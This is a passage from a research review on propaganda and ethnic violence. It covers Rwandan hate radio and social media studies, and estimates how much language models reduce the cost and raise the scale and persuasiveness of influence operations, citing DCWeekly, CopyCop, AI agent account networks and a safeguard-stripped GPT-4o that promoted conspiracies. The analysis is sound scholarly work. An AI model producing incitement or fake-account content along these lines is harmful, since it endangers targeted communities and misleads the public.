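Reception in neighbouring villages also increased violence, but only militia violence and only within about 10 kilometres. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes this to the radio persuading some militia members, who then recruited people nearby or set an example for them, although news of the broadcasts could also have spread by word of mouth. A perpetrator interviewed for another study described militia reinforcements arriving by vehicle from surrounding areas to lead the bigger attacks.

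In total, Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 participants to RTLM, or 9.9 per cent of everyone prosecuted. The station accounted for 29 per cent of militia participation but 6.5 per cent of individual participation. Of the roughly 22,000 militia participants attributed to the station, about 16,000 came from spillovers between villages and 6,000 from reception in the village itself. The spillover figure is imprecise, as the low end of its 95 per cent confidence interval is about a quarter of the central estimate.

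The figure of 51,000 counts participants, not victims. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, RTLM would have caused about 50,000 Tutsi deaths, but Yanagizawa-Drott calls that assumption speculative. The calculation also leaves out what the hardliners might have done without RTLM, such as taking over another station or sending out more speakers.

Two checks make the main result more credible. Radio Rwanda, the government station, broadcast much less extreme material, and its reception had no significant effect on prosecutions, so access to radio in general doesn't explain the pattern. Because some villages may have prosecuted more thoroughly than others, Yanagizawa-Drott also used a household survey from 1999 and 2000. Mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more of their children, particularly sons, whom the killers had targeted more often.

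The comparison is between villages that could hear RTLM and villages that could not, so it doesn't show whether a second station, or twice as many inflammatory scripts, would have drawn in more people. It is better evidence about the effect of reaching an audience than about the effect of making scripts cheaper to write.

### Objections to the Rwandan estimate

The political scientist Scott Straus had reached a more sceptical conclusion in 2007, after interviewing 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed. Most said that local people had mobilised them, and few gave radio as the main reason. Straus also pointed out that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing, so they could not have caused it.

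Straus argued mainly that radio messages "take on significance only when situated in a broader context of violence". Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a commentary on an early draft of the radio study, noted that the comparison between villages cannot disprove this. Every village in the data was in a country with a civil war, an assassinated president and a government that wanted the killing done. The study estimates what RTLM added under those conditions, and the same scripts might have had very little effect in Rwanda ten years earlier.

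The two accounts are largely compatible. If RTLM was responsible for a tenth of participation, nine participants in ten would have taken part without it. Someone recruited by a neighbour who had listened to RTLM would also truthfully tell an interviewer that a neighbour had recruited him. Straus himself found signs that the broadcasts had encouraged some hardliners. The objection about timing applies to the late broadcasts, but RTLM had been on the air since July 1993 and was spreading hostility toward Tutsi before the genocide.

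Danning (2018), who then worked for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, an American free-speech group, disputes the study's measure of exposure. *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* argues that reception in a village is a poor guide to who was listening. The reception data imply that about 20 per cent of the population could pick up RTLM, yet 34 per cent of households owned a radio. In Zambia and Kenya, researchers found that people carried radios to the fields and listened together in bars and markets. Much of Rwanda's farmland is on slopes, where the signal is better than in the valleys. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop in the mornings, then climbed down and told people what he had heard.

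Danning is probably right that people in villages with poor reception often heard the broadcasts or heard about them. If RTLM also influenced villages that the study counts as unexposed, the difference between exposed and unexposed villages would understate its effect. The estimate could be too high, though, if errors in the reception data were related to something else that affected violence. Danning suggests this could have happened when a government programme encouraged rural families to move to hillsides or valley bottoms, because their choice may have depended on the same terrain that shaped the predicted signal.

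Danning also tested whether radio reception helps to predict participation. Danning fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages, then used it to guess which of two other villages had more participants. The model was right 64.4 per cent of the time with reception included and 64.5 per cent without it. This lowers confidence in the original finding somewhat, but a real cause with a modest effect can easily fail to improve predictions, because villages differed in many other ways.

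Other research on Rwanda gives mixed support. Danning cites work by Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who compared whole communes and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing. Her earlier research, however, found that violence began sooner in communes with better coverage. Comparing communes may again introduce bias from where the founders put their transmitters, since most of the variation in reception was between communes. In Maraba, a commune that Omar McDoom studied, killing began nearly two weeks after the president's assassination and one day after his successor visited. Most of the local Tutsi were dead within four days. Radio can't have mattered much there, but Maraba also had poor reception.

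The estimate of 10 per cent is therefore plausible but uncertain. Neither Straus nor Danning claims that RTLM had no effect. Danning accepts that it probably affected particular killings, because presenters sometimes named people, said where to find them and read out the number plates of those trying to escape.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

Around a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016. Two German organisations recorded 3,335 anti-refugee incidents between January 2015 and early 2017. Most involved damage to refugee homes, but there were also 534 assaults and 225 arson attacks. In *Fanning the flames of hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2021) argue that social media helped turn hostile speech into some of these crimes. The figures below come from their May 2019 draft, which describes the method in detail.

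Müller and Schwarz used the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), an anti-immigration party. They counted the page's posts containing the German word for refugee each week, and estimated how many residents of each of 4,466 municipalities were active on the page. If Facebook spreads hostility, attacks should rise more in municipalities with many AfD page users when posts about refugees increase nationally, and they did. For example, Bochum and Hannover differed by about one standard deviation in AfD page users. The model predicts a larger rise in attacks between a quiet week and a busy one in the city with more users, and the extra rise equals 35 per cent of the average attack rate.

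The study tested whether towns with many AfD page users simply had more people who were ready to attack refugees. It found that the party's vote share did not explain the pattern after accounting for Facebook use. Attacks were about 70 per cent below average during 313 severe local internet outages, and about 40 per cent below average in weeks with one of eight major Facebook outages. In both cases, the link between posts and attacks in places with many users disappeared.

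The evidence from the local outages is weaker than it seems because it depends on very few crimes. There were 3,335 incidents across 4,466 municipalities and 111 weeks, so the 313 municipality-weeks with local outages would have contained about two incidents at the average rate. The Facebook outages affected the whole country and so involve many more incidents, but there were only eight. Müller and Schwarz did repeat the analysis with 500 sets of randomly chosen "outages" of each kind. The real local outages gave a stronger result than 97 per cent of the random sets, and the real Facebook outages gave a stronger result than 95 per cent.

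An earlier draft drew heavy criticism in August 2018, after The New York Times reported that attacks rose by about 50 per cent wherever Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* (2018) pointed out that the authors had already lowered the figure to 35 per cent. It also cited the statistician Dean Eckles, who was suspicious that every robustness test supported the result, since good tests should show where a finding fails to hold. Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018) argued that the authors' estimate that Facebook drove one tenth of anti-refugee violence was more relevant than the 50 per cent, which described differences between places.

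Critics particularly disliked the use of local activity on a Facebook page for Nutella, the chocolate spread, to measure general Facebook use. The authors chose this measure because Facebook did not publish usage figures for each town. Marginal Revolution noted that the German data contained only 21,915 interactions with the page across more than 4,000 municipalities. Schwarz told Euronews that no perfect measure existed, and that the page was a valid substitute because activity on it was unrelated to far-right activity. In the 2019 draft, the main results use the AfD page, and the Nutella measure is only a further check.

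Marginal Revolution also suggested that national events such as the Cologne attacks might explain the correlation. The later draft partly addresses this objection by comparing municipalities within the same week, which controls for anything that affected the whole country equally. This comparison doesn't fully rule out that the same news had a stronger effect in towns with many angry residents, whether or not they used Facebook.

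Evidence also comes from a later German law, the Network Enforcement Act, which requires large platforms to remove hateful posts within 24 hours. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that far-right users posted less toxic material after the law, and that anti-refugee hate crimes fell in towns with more far-right Facebook users. Müller and Schwarz also wrote the original study, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it doesn't rely on outages.

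### Russia and Bosnia

Social media's effect in Russia depended strongly on the city. *Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2024) studied VK, the country's most popular social network, in 625 cities. VK's founder had studied at St Petersburg State University, and cities that happened to send more students there while he attended later had more VK users. The researchers used this chance variation to separate the effect of VK from other differences between cities. They measured nationalism before VK existed by each city's 2003 vote for Rodina, an openly nationalist party.

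Between 2007 and 2015, having 10 per cent more VK users raised hate crime by 21.7 per cent in the cities where Rodina had done best, but made almost no difference where it had done worst. The researchers found no consistent effect across all cities, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one. Between 2004 and 2006, before VK, there was no sign of a similar rise in the cities that would later have more users, even where nationalism was strong. The records for those years are incomplete, which weakens this check.

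The researchers also surveyed 4,447 people in 124 cities in 2018. People often hide prejudice when asked about it directly, so respondents said only how many statements on a list they agreed with, not which ones. Half of them, chosen at random, saw an additional statement about disliking some ethnicities, and the difference in the average count between the two halves showed how many people agreed with it. About 38 per cent did, compared with 33 per cent who admitted it when asked directly. A 10 per cent increase in VK users raised the share measured with the list by 9.5 percentage points. That is a very large effect for such a small increase, and the median city had only 39 respondents, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

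In a July 2019 experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Nejla Asimovic and colleagues had some participants stay off Facebook during a week of remembrance for the genocide of Bosniaks in the 1990s, while others kept using it. Reason's *Using Facebook Actually Reduces Ethnic Tension, New Study Finds* reports that those who stayed off Facebook disliked other ethnic groups more by the end of the week. The effect was strongest among people in ethnically homogeneous communities, who might have met members of other groups only on Facebook.

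The researchers gave two possible explanations. Contact and discussion online may have improved the attitudes of people who stayed on Facebook, or those who left may have become more hostile because they spent the week hearing only their own community and the official commemorations. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence on attitudes than the German or Russian comparisons, but the experiment lasted only one week and measured attitudes rather than actions. Participants who left Facebook also lost everything on it, including friends' photographs and messages from people in other groups, whereas the German study looked specifically at anti-refugee posts.

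Leaving Facebook can have different effects in different places. Bursztyn and colleagues cite an American experiment in which people who left it before the 2018 midterm elections became less politically polarised. The effect probably depends a lot on what people hear offline. In a town where everyone shares the same prejudice, Facebook may be more moderate than what people hear from their neighbours.

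### Effects are larger where hostility already exists

The Russian result fits several studies that Danning reviews, in which propaganda worked mainly on people already inclined to agree with it. Radio under the Nazis increased denunciations of Jews in areas with a history of antisemitism, but reduced them where antisemitism had been weak. In the United States, broadband internet increased racial hate crime only in areas with more racism. In Indonesia, politicians' campaigns against the Chinese minority led to riots only where local conditions made the accusations seem relevant.

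*From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Müller and Schwarz, 2023) found that US counties with more Twitter users had more anti-Muslim hate crimes after the 2016 presidential primaries. It also found that Donald Trump's tweets about Muslims predicted more hate crimes in the following days. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, the tweets had this effect in places that already had nationalist groups.

The effect of propaganda has varied with education as well as with existing hostility. In Rwanda, RTLM had about half the effect in communes where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was only six percentage points (one standard deviation) higher. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers. This supports giving people alternative sources of news, though communes with more education may also have differed in other ways that reduced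 the effect.

Propaganda can also affect people it wasn't aimed at. Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian radio gave more support to extreme Croatian nationalist parties. The broadcasts apparently made some Croats more hostile to Serbs.

If existing hostility is this important, more inciting material should do the most harm in places that are already tense.

### Persuasion and coordination

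Propaganda can increase violence without making anyone more hateful. People who already want to attack may hold back because they are alone or expect punishment. If a broadcast tells them where to go, that others are joining in, or that the police won't interfere, they may attack.

Some of the evidence points to this kind of coordination. In Russia, the extra hate crimes in nationalist cities were especially likely to involve several perpetrators, as one would expect if VK helped like-minded people find each other. In Rwanda, militia violence hardly rose with radio reception until a large share of a village could hear RTLM, and then it rose sharply. The estimates for separate levels of reception are imprecise, but this pattern may arise because people are more willing to join in when they know their neighbours have heard the same call.

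Marginal Revolution interpreted the German outages the same way, arguing that racist beliefs would hardly fade because someone lost Facebook for a few days, so if attacks fell, people had probably been using it to organise. But Müller and Schwarz found that Facebook posts were linked to assault, arson and other damage to property, and not significantly to incidents at demonstrations, which need more organising than most attacks. The link also weakened in weeks when other news, such as the Brexit vote or the European football championship, competed for attention. An angry post might therefore prompt someone who is already hostile to act that night, without changing their beliefs much or helping them meet anyone.

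Coordination can't explain all of the violence, because ethnic hate crimes by single perpetrators also increased in Russia's more nationalist cities, and the survey there found more hidden xenophobia where more people used VK. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that both persuasion and coordination contributed. Nobody has established how much of the violence was due to each.

Mobile phone coverage makes an interesting comparison because it brings no particular message. Danning cites three studies that linked better coverage to more violent collective action in Africa. But another study found less violent conflict in parts of Myanmar with better coverage, and in Iraq better coverage was associated with fewer attacks on government and coalition troops. Phones can help attackers gather, but they can also help residents warn each other, check a rumour or call the authorities.

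## What language models save on writing propaganda

People had to write the scripts for hate radio in Rwanda and the anti-refugee posts in Germany, both of which seem to have added to violence. Language models can now do that work for much less money. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates that a fairly reliable model would cut the cost of writing short social media posts by about two thirds, even if a person checked every post.

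### Musser's cost model

Musser's model starts with a writer who earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour. Each post then costs:

w / L

Propaganda operations don't publish their wages, so Musser used job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations. These sources implied pay of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. The faster rate comes from a reporter who applied to a group called Cyber Front Z and learned that it expected 200 comments per shift. A post could therefore cost between $0.06 and $1.91. Musser drew wages and speeds at random from the two ranges, and the average cost per post was $0.44.

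If the operation uses a language model, the same employee asks for drafts, reads them and throws out the bad ones. Let α be how many times faster this is than writing a post, c the computing cost of a draft, and p the share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit. A usable post then costs:

(w / (αL) + c) / p

The part in brackets is the cost of one draft. Dividing by p adds the cost of the rejected drafts. If half the drafts are unusable, for example, each usable post costs as much as two drafts.

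The least certain number is α, which is how many times faster a propagandist can review a machine-written post than write one. Musser had no data on this, so the range of 2 to 10 comes from studies of programmers who used AI to complete code. Over that range, the model becomes cheaper than a human writer once about 25 per cent of its drafts are usable (95 per cent interval 12 to 51 per cent). Computing costs so little compared with wages that the model saves money roughly when α > 1/p, where p is the share of drafts that are usable. If only one draft in four is usable, reviewing has to be more than four times as fast as writing.

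When 75 per cent of drafts are usable, language models cut the cost of writing propaganda by about two thirds on average. Over a campaign of 10 million posts, the average saving is $3 million, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

Suppose an operation wants 10,000 posts, a writer would charge $0.44 for each, α is 6, p is 0.75 and c is $0.01. The costs are:

- Human writers: 10,000 × $0.44 = $4,400.
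- A model with a human reviewer: 10,000 × ($0.44 / 6 + $0.01) / 0.75, or about $1,100.
- A model without a reviewer: 10,000 × $0.01 = $100.

The reviewed version saves 75 per cent here, a little more than Musser's average, because Musser's range includes slower reviewers. With α at 2, the saving would be only 30 per cent. The unreviewed version is cheaper partly because its output is worse, since the operation would publish about 2,500 unusable posts. Musser mentions networks of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, presumably because nobody had read it first.

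Language models also save time. At 15 posts an hour, the middle of Musser's range, one person would need 667 hours to write 10,000 posts. Reviewing enough of a model's drafts to get 10,000 usable posts would take about 148 hours, or roughly a month's work.

### Prices and human review since 2023

When Musser wrote, OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for text from GPT-4, its best model at the time. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. In November 2026, according to the software developer Willison (2026), the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic cost $40 per million output tokens, and the cheapest from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cost $0.50. At the 2026 prices, 10,000 posts of about 40 tokens each, the length Musser assumed, would cost $16 from one of the best models and 20 cents from one of the cheapest.

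Actual bills would be higher, since users also pay for the instructions they send and for any reasoning the model does before it answers. But an operation no longer needs the best model to match what GPT-4 could do in 2023. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task.

Cheaper computing saves little as long as a person reviews every draft. If c in the example fell to zero, the cost of the reviewed posts would drop only from $1,100 to about $980. If every draft were also usable, reading them would still cost about $730, so the operation could save much more only by ending review.

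Musser expected most campaigns to keep a reviewer because the models of 2023 were too unreliable, except campaigns meant only to distract people, where the quality of each post hardly matters. At least one large operation now seems to review very little. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,646 French articles published between December 2024 and December 2025 on 84 sites belonging to CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of imitation news sites. On 50 of the sites they found text the model had left in by mistake, such as comments on how well an article followed its instructions. They flagged 238 articles, or 9 per cent.

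An editor skimming these articles would have caught many of the mistakes. The count is approximate because the researchers used a language model to find the mistakes, and some of the text it flagged, such as English subscription notices, could have come from elsewhere. The operators probably used open-weight models from Meta's Llama 3 family.

For an operation like CopyCop, the example's cost without human review is therefore more realistic than its cost with review, and at current prices it is well below $100. People trying to start a riot might be more careful, because a rumour that gets the name of a mosque or a market wrong may not convince anyone who lives nearby. But they could check only the few posts that matter, which would take minutes.

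### When writing is a small part of the cost

Musser's model covers only the cost of writing, and Musser notes that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing the content. If writing is a tenth of an operation's total cost, making it free would cut the total by only a tenth. The table applies the worked example to three operations that differ only in how much they spend on things other than writing. The shares are hypothetical.

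| Writing's share of total cost | Total with human writers | Total with a model and a reviewer | Total with a model and no reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $44,000 | $40,700 (7 per cent less) | $39,700 (10 per cent less) |
| 50 per cent | $8,800 | $5,500 (37 per cent less) | $4,500 (49 per cent less) |
| 90 per cent | $4,900 | $1,600 (67 per cent less) | $600 (88 per cent less) |

Myanmar's army was probably closer to the first row, at least for hate speech. UN investigators counted 10,485 items of hate speech on military-linked pages, about as many as the posts in the example. At Musser's average rate, paying people to write them all from scratch would have cost about $4,600. That is a trivial sum for an army and would hardly have deterred it from its campaign.

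Much of the incitement in communal conflicts probably comes from unpaid people who write because they are angry or afraid, as the accusers of Meareg Amare in Ethiopia may have done. A model saves these writers some time but no money, because their wage, w, is zero.

Besides saving money, a smaller staff can make an operation easier to keep secret. The public knows about the Myanmar campaign partly because five people talked to a newspaper. But some operations may not use language models to cut staff or costs. Musser points out that a propaganda department whose budget depends on its headcount has a reason to keep its writers, and that Russian operations made little use of deepfakes for years after the technology became available.

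### DCWeekly before and after AI

An operation can also publish more on the same budget, as a Russian-backed website called DCWeekly apparently did. It posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists, until the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues had already collected its articles for *Generative propaganda* (2025), including 22,889 from April to November 2023.

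The site began using AI to write its articles on about 20 September 2023. Until then it had copied articles word for word, mostly from the far-right American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and sometimes replaced the original outlet's name with its own. Afterwards, its articles used the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories from Fox News and Russian state media, but with new wording. One article included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

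The site's daily output was 2.4 times as high after the switch as before. Wack and colleagues used the site's busier months as the baseline, because it had published much less in the two months just before the switch. They couldn't rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time, such as the number of staff.

The typical article also mixed more topics. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how each article's content was divided among 28 topics. Average entropy, a measure of how evenly the content was spread across them, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered a wider range of topics. But the site did draw on a wider range of sources, since a model could translate Russian reports and give mainstream American ones the slant the operators wanted.

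To see whether quality had fallen, Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 American adults. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Participants read an article, then rated how much they agreed with its main claim and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the site equally credible whether they read an older or a newer article. With only 20 articles on one subject, the survey could have missed a modest difference.

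This is good evidence that a real operation published more after adopting AI without becoming noticeably less convincing. It is weaker evidence that AI saved money on writing, because nobody outside the operation knows its costs, and the site had hardly paid for writing before, when it copied its articles. The model gave it control over tone and original wording, so readers couldn't expose the copying by searching for a sentence. The operation also used AI to score articles by importance, probably to help decide which ones to rewrite, so the model took over some of an editor's work.

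Most of DCWeekly's articles were there to make it look like a real news site. The operation used the site to spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including some members of Congress, repeated that story on social media. A human writer could have produced a dozen stories in a few days. Writing the thousands of other articles by hand would have taken much longer, although DCWeekly had previously copied articles instead. Several similar sites appeared soon after the BBC report, so exposure seems to have done little to hinder the operators.

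### Writing in a language the author doesn't know

The savings should be larger for outsiders than for local groups. A foreign government that wants to inflame a conflict in Ethiopia has to find people who write fluent Amharic, pay them and trust them to keep quiet, while a local militia already has such people. Musser notes that stilted phrasing and literally translated idioms have often given foreign operations away, and that models are less likely to make these mistakes. The cost formula leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the posts are equally good whoever writes them.

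Outsiders can't check what the model writes. A model whose drafts are usable only a third of the time can still save money if a fluent reviewer picks out the good ones, but an operation without a reviewer can't tell which those are. It could use a second model to check the drafts, but that model may have the same gaps in the language. Some of the CopyCop sites published flawed text even in French, a language with an enormous amount of text online. Icard and colleagues found 42 articles with stray English, including sentences that switched languages halfway through.

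The published tests for the languages of the conflicts in Myanmar and Ethiopia give useful evidence of how well language models understand and translate them, but much less evidence of whether a model's post sounds as if a local person wrote it.

*BURMESE-SAN* (Aung, Montalan and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of language models in Burmese. Its 3,920 items, assembled with native speakers, cover seven tasks, including translation, summarising news and detecting hate speech. Commercial models did best, and open-weight models with extra training on Southeast Asian languages narrowed the gap. Newer models were substantially better than older ones, and size alone mattered less than design and training. But formal and informal Burmese can differ a lot in vocabulary and structure, and the researchers wrote their instructions to the models in formal Burmese. They also scored the writing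 tasks automatically instead of asking readers whether the text sounded natural. A model could therefore do well on the test and still write Facebook comments that sound too formal.

Google's Gemini 2.0 identified the topic of a text about as well in Amharic as in English, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026). That task tests reading, and the models did worse at translating into African languages. All of them performed better on average in English than in African languages. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1, the two strongest models the report compared, are now several generations old, so current models probably write better Amharic than these results suggest.

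The evidence on Tigrinya is even more limited. *LLM Probe* (2026) tested only open-weight models and left out informal language, so it can't show how well the leading commercial models would imitate an ordinary Tigrinya speaker online. None of these studies covers Hindi. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and far more digital text than the other three languages, so models very likely write it better, though perhaps not in every regional variety.

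Models also need more tokens for some scripts. *The African Language Tax* (2026) found that Amharic takes 2.5 to 9.7 times as many tokens as English, and Tigrinya 2.8 to 8.9 times as many, depending on how a model splits up text. This is a serious expense for a company that serves millions of customers, but even a tenfold increase would raise a propagandist's output cost for 10,000 posts from one of the best models to only about $160.

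Outsiders therefore probably gain most in widely written languages such as Hindi, where they can trust the output without reading it. In Tigrinya they may still need a local speaker, at least for posts that have to pass as a neighbour's. But incitement can be very short, like the false warnings in Myanmar, and a model is less likely to make a revealing mistake in three sentences than in an article.

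### Demand and attention

Cheaper writing leads to more violence only if a shortage of writing was holding propagandists back. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that no such shortage exists for misinformation in general. More supply would lead people to read more misinformation only if they wanted some that they couldn't already find. False stories are already abundant, free and easy to make, and most go unnoticed. The average internet user sees very little misinformation, while a small group of very active users, who tend to be strongly partisan or to distrust institutions, reads most of it. On this view, reaching people is the main expense, because their attention is limited and more posts don't increase it.

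They make a similar argument about quality. Propagandists could already have made their material look more professional, and AI can improve reliable news too. People in the countries they discuss see far more reliable news than misinformation, so AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to benefit more overall.

Later events have given the argument some support. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many had predicted from generative AI did not happen. They cite an American experiment in which about 1.7 million persuadable voters were exposed to an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. If that much repetition hardly changes votes, making repetition cheaper is of little use to a campaign.

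Myanmar and Ethiopia, where hostile messages were already plentiful, fit this argument fairly well. Its advocates could add that the Rwandan radio station RTLM never seems to have run short of scripts.

But most of the evidence comes from wealthy democracies with many competing news outlets. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge this and say they can't rule out a larger negative effect elsewhere. Facebook users in Myanmar and wartime Ethiopia had few other sources of news. Where reliable news is scarce, a false story has much less competition, and the figure of 20 to 100 doesn't apply. AI could also help more there, for example by translating reliable reports into languages that have few journalists.

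The average user is also the wrong person to study if the concern is violence. A few dozen men can burn down a street, so the small group that already seeks out hostile material matters far more for violence than for an election, which millions of votes decide. But these people have the least need for new material, because they know where to find hostile material that already exists.

After a murder or a fire, people in the town want to know what happened that night, which old propaganda doesn't cover. Whoever posts a plausible account first may have the town's attention for several hours. Local people can write such a post as quickly as a model can. A model would be more useful to someone far away who wanted to post accounts in twenty towns and four languages at once.

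*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) found that AI-generated misinformation on X was highly viral even though it was more likely to come from smaller accounts. This is some evidence that AI-made material can find an audience without an established following. The finding may overstate how often such material spreads, because people are more likely to notice and check a false post once it has spread. Studies of known misinformation can therefore easily miss the many posts that nobody read.

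Another reply is that models do more than add volume. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier bots as repetitive and poor at conversation, and human operators as convincing but slow and expensive. A group of AI agents can run many accounts for months, each with its own voice, and make a fringe opinion look like what everyone thinks. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier considered a similar use, chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them, but set it aside as speculative. It is now technically feasible. But Olejnik and colleagues tested their system on simulated users, so their results don't show that it would persuade real ones. They also assume that a post has no effect until somebody sees it.

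Language models can also lower some of the cost of reaching people, because pages attract followers partly by publishing things people want to read. Myanmar's army built much of its audience with celebrity pages, and the website DCWeekly needed thousands of ordinary articles to look like a newspaper. A model can produce this kind of filler almost for free. But it can't supply the reputation of a real war hero or a well-known monk, which also drew followers in Myanmar.

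## Whether machine-written propaganda makes people more hostile

Making propaganda cheaper to produce adds to violence only if the propaganda changes the people who read it. In experiments, machine-written propaganda persuades readers about as well as propaganda written by people. But agreeing with a false claim is very different from hurting a neighbour, and researchers have studied little beyond agreement.

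Propaganda can have at least four effects. A reader may believe a claim, for example that people from the next village poisoned a well. The reader may come to dislike the group, approve of violence against it, or take part in an attack. These effects don't always occur together. Someone can believe the story about the well but want the police to deal with it, and someone else can join a mob without believing the story, because staying at home looks dangerous.

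Most experiments with AI text measure whether readers agree with it. A few measure dislike of a group, mainly to see whether AI can reduce it. At least one asked people about political violence as a side question. No published experiment appears to have measured whether AI text makes people take part in violence.

### Agreement with a claim

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test, run in December 2021 with GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that probably had Iranian or Russian state backing, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. Each of the 8,221 American participants read articles on two topics and said how much they agreed with the main claim of each, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. For comparison,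 participants also rated the claims from the four topics they had not read about.

Among people who read no article, 24.4 per cent agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. Two of the 18 machine-written articles failed to make the intended point, and without them the difference between the human and machine articles was no longer statistically significant. When a person improved the instructions and kept only the best article on each topic, agreement reached 52.7 per cent, higher than for the originals.

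Only 39 per cent of readers found the originals trustworthy, so they were easy to match. Most of the claims concerned foreign policy, on which many participants probably had no firm opinion, and participants answered just after reading. But the comparison between human and machine is sound, and its result is consistent with the DCWeekly survey, in which articles from before and after the switch to AI were about equally persuasive.

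Telling readers that AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages about policy shifted opinions by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone who saw a label naming AI as the author believed the label, but it made no significant difference to how much their opinions changed.

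Propagandists also rely on repetition, because people tend to judge familiar claims as truer. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested whether a model could make repetition more persuasive by rewording each post. The posts came from two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about Covid-19. Some of the 1,200 participants saw copies of the same post, some saw AI paraphrases, and a control group saw other material. Neither copies nor paraphrases significantly increased belief overall. In an exploratory analysis, paraphrases increased belief in the exact claim more among Republicans, who were already more inclined to believe it, than among Democrats.

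The paraphrases slightly increased participants' estimates of how many other people believed the story. Copies had no significant effect on these estimates, but the difference between copies and paraphrases was not significant either. This small effect may matter more for violence than the result on belief if, as the Rwandan radio study suggested, people are more likely to join in when they think their neighbours will.

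### Conversation and tailoring

A language model can also argue with people one at a time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. With GPT-4o, a conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 it was 52 per cent more. The message shifted opinions by roughly 7 points on a 100-point scale, and the conversation by roughly 10. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

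The models persuaded mostly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. A propagandist may not need one of the best models. After extra training for persuasion, a small open-weight model shifted people's views by about 9 points instead of 6, making it as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

AI is now better than expert humans at changing people's opinions in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. But when the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed, its lead over debaters who had received further coaching disappeared. Rumours before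 a riot are usually a few sentences long, so a model writing one would lose most of this advantage.

The evidence so far suggests that tailoring a message to each reader adds little, although many people expect tailoring to be what makes AI most dangerous. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also age, gender, party and other personal details. On average this added 0.43 points, and no tailoring method added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found effects of 2.5 to 4 points on subjects including immigration, but no evidence that either tailoring or conversation beat a single generic message. The finding on conversation conflicts with the British result, which is the better guide because that study was large enough to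 detect differences of less than half a point.

These experiments tailored arguments to a person's opinions and background. Inciters more often need to tailor a message to a place, by using the local dialect and naming the street where last night's fire happened. Local tailoring takes only one version per town and might add much more than 0.43 points, but none of these studies compared a locally tailored message with a generic one.

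Incitement often takes the form of a conspiracy theory about the other group. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, the model was a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as effective at promoting the theories.

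Much of the new belief was shallow. After a second conversation in which a model corrected the false claims, belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. The model's arguments for a theory also had little effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, so the new believers were not especially keen to spread it. But the correction came within minutes and addressed each false claim, and people who hear a rumour about a murdered child may act before anyone corrects it.

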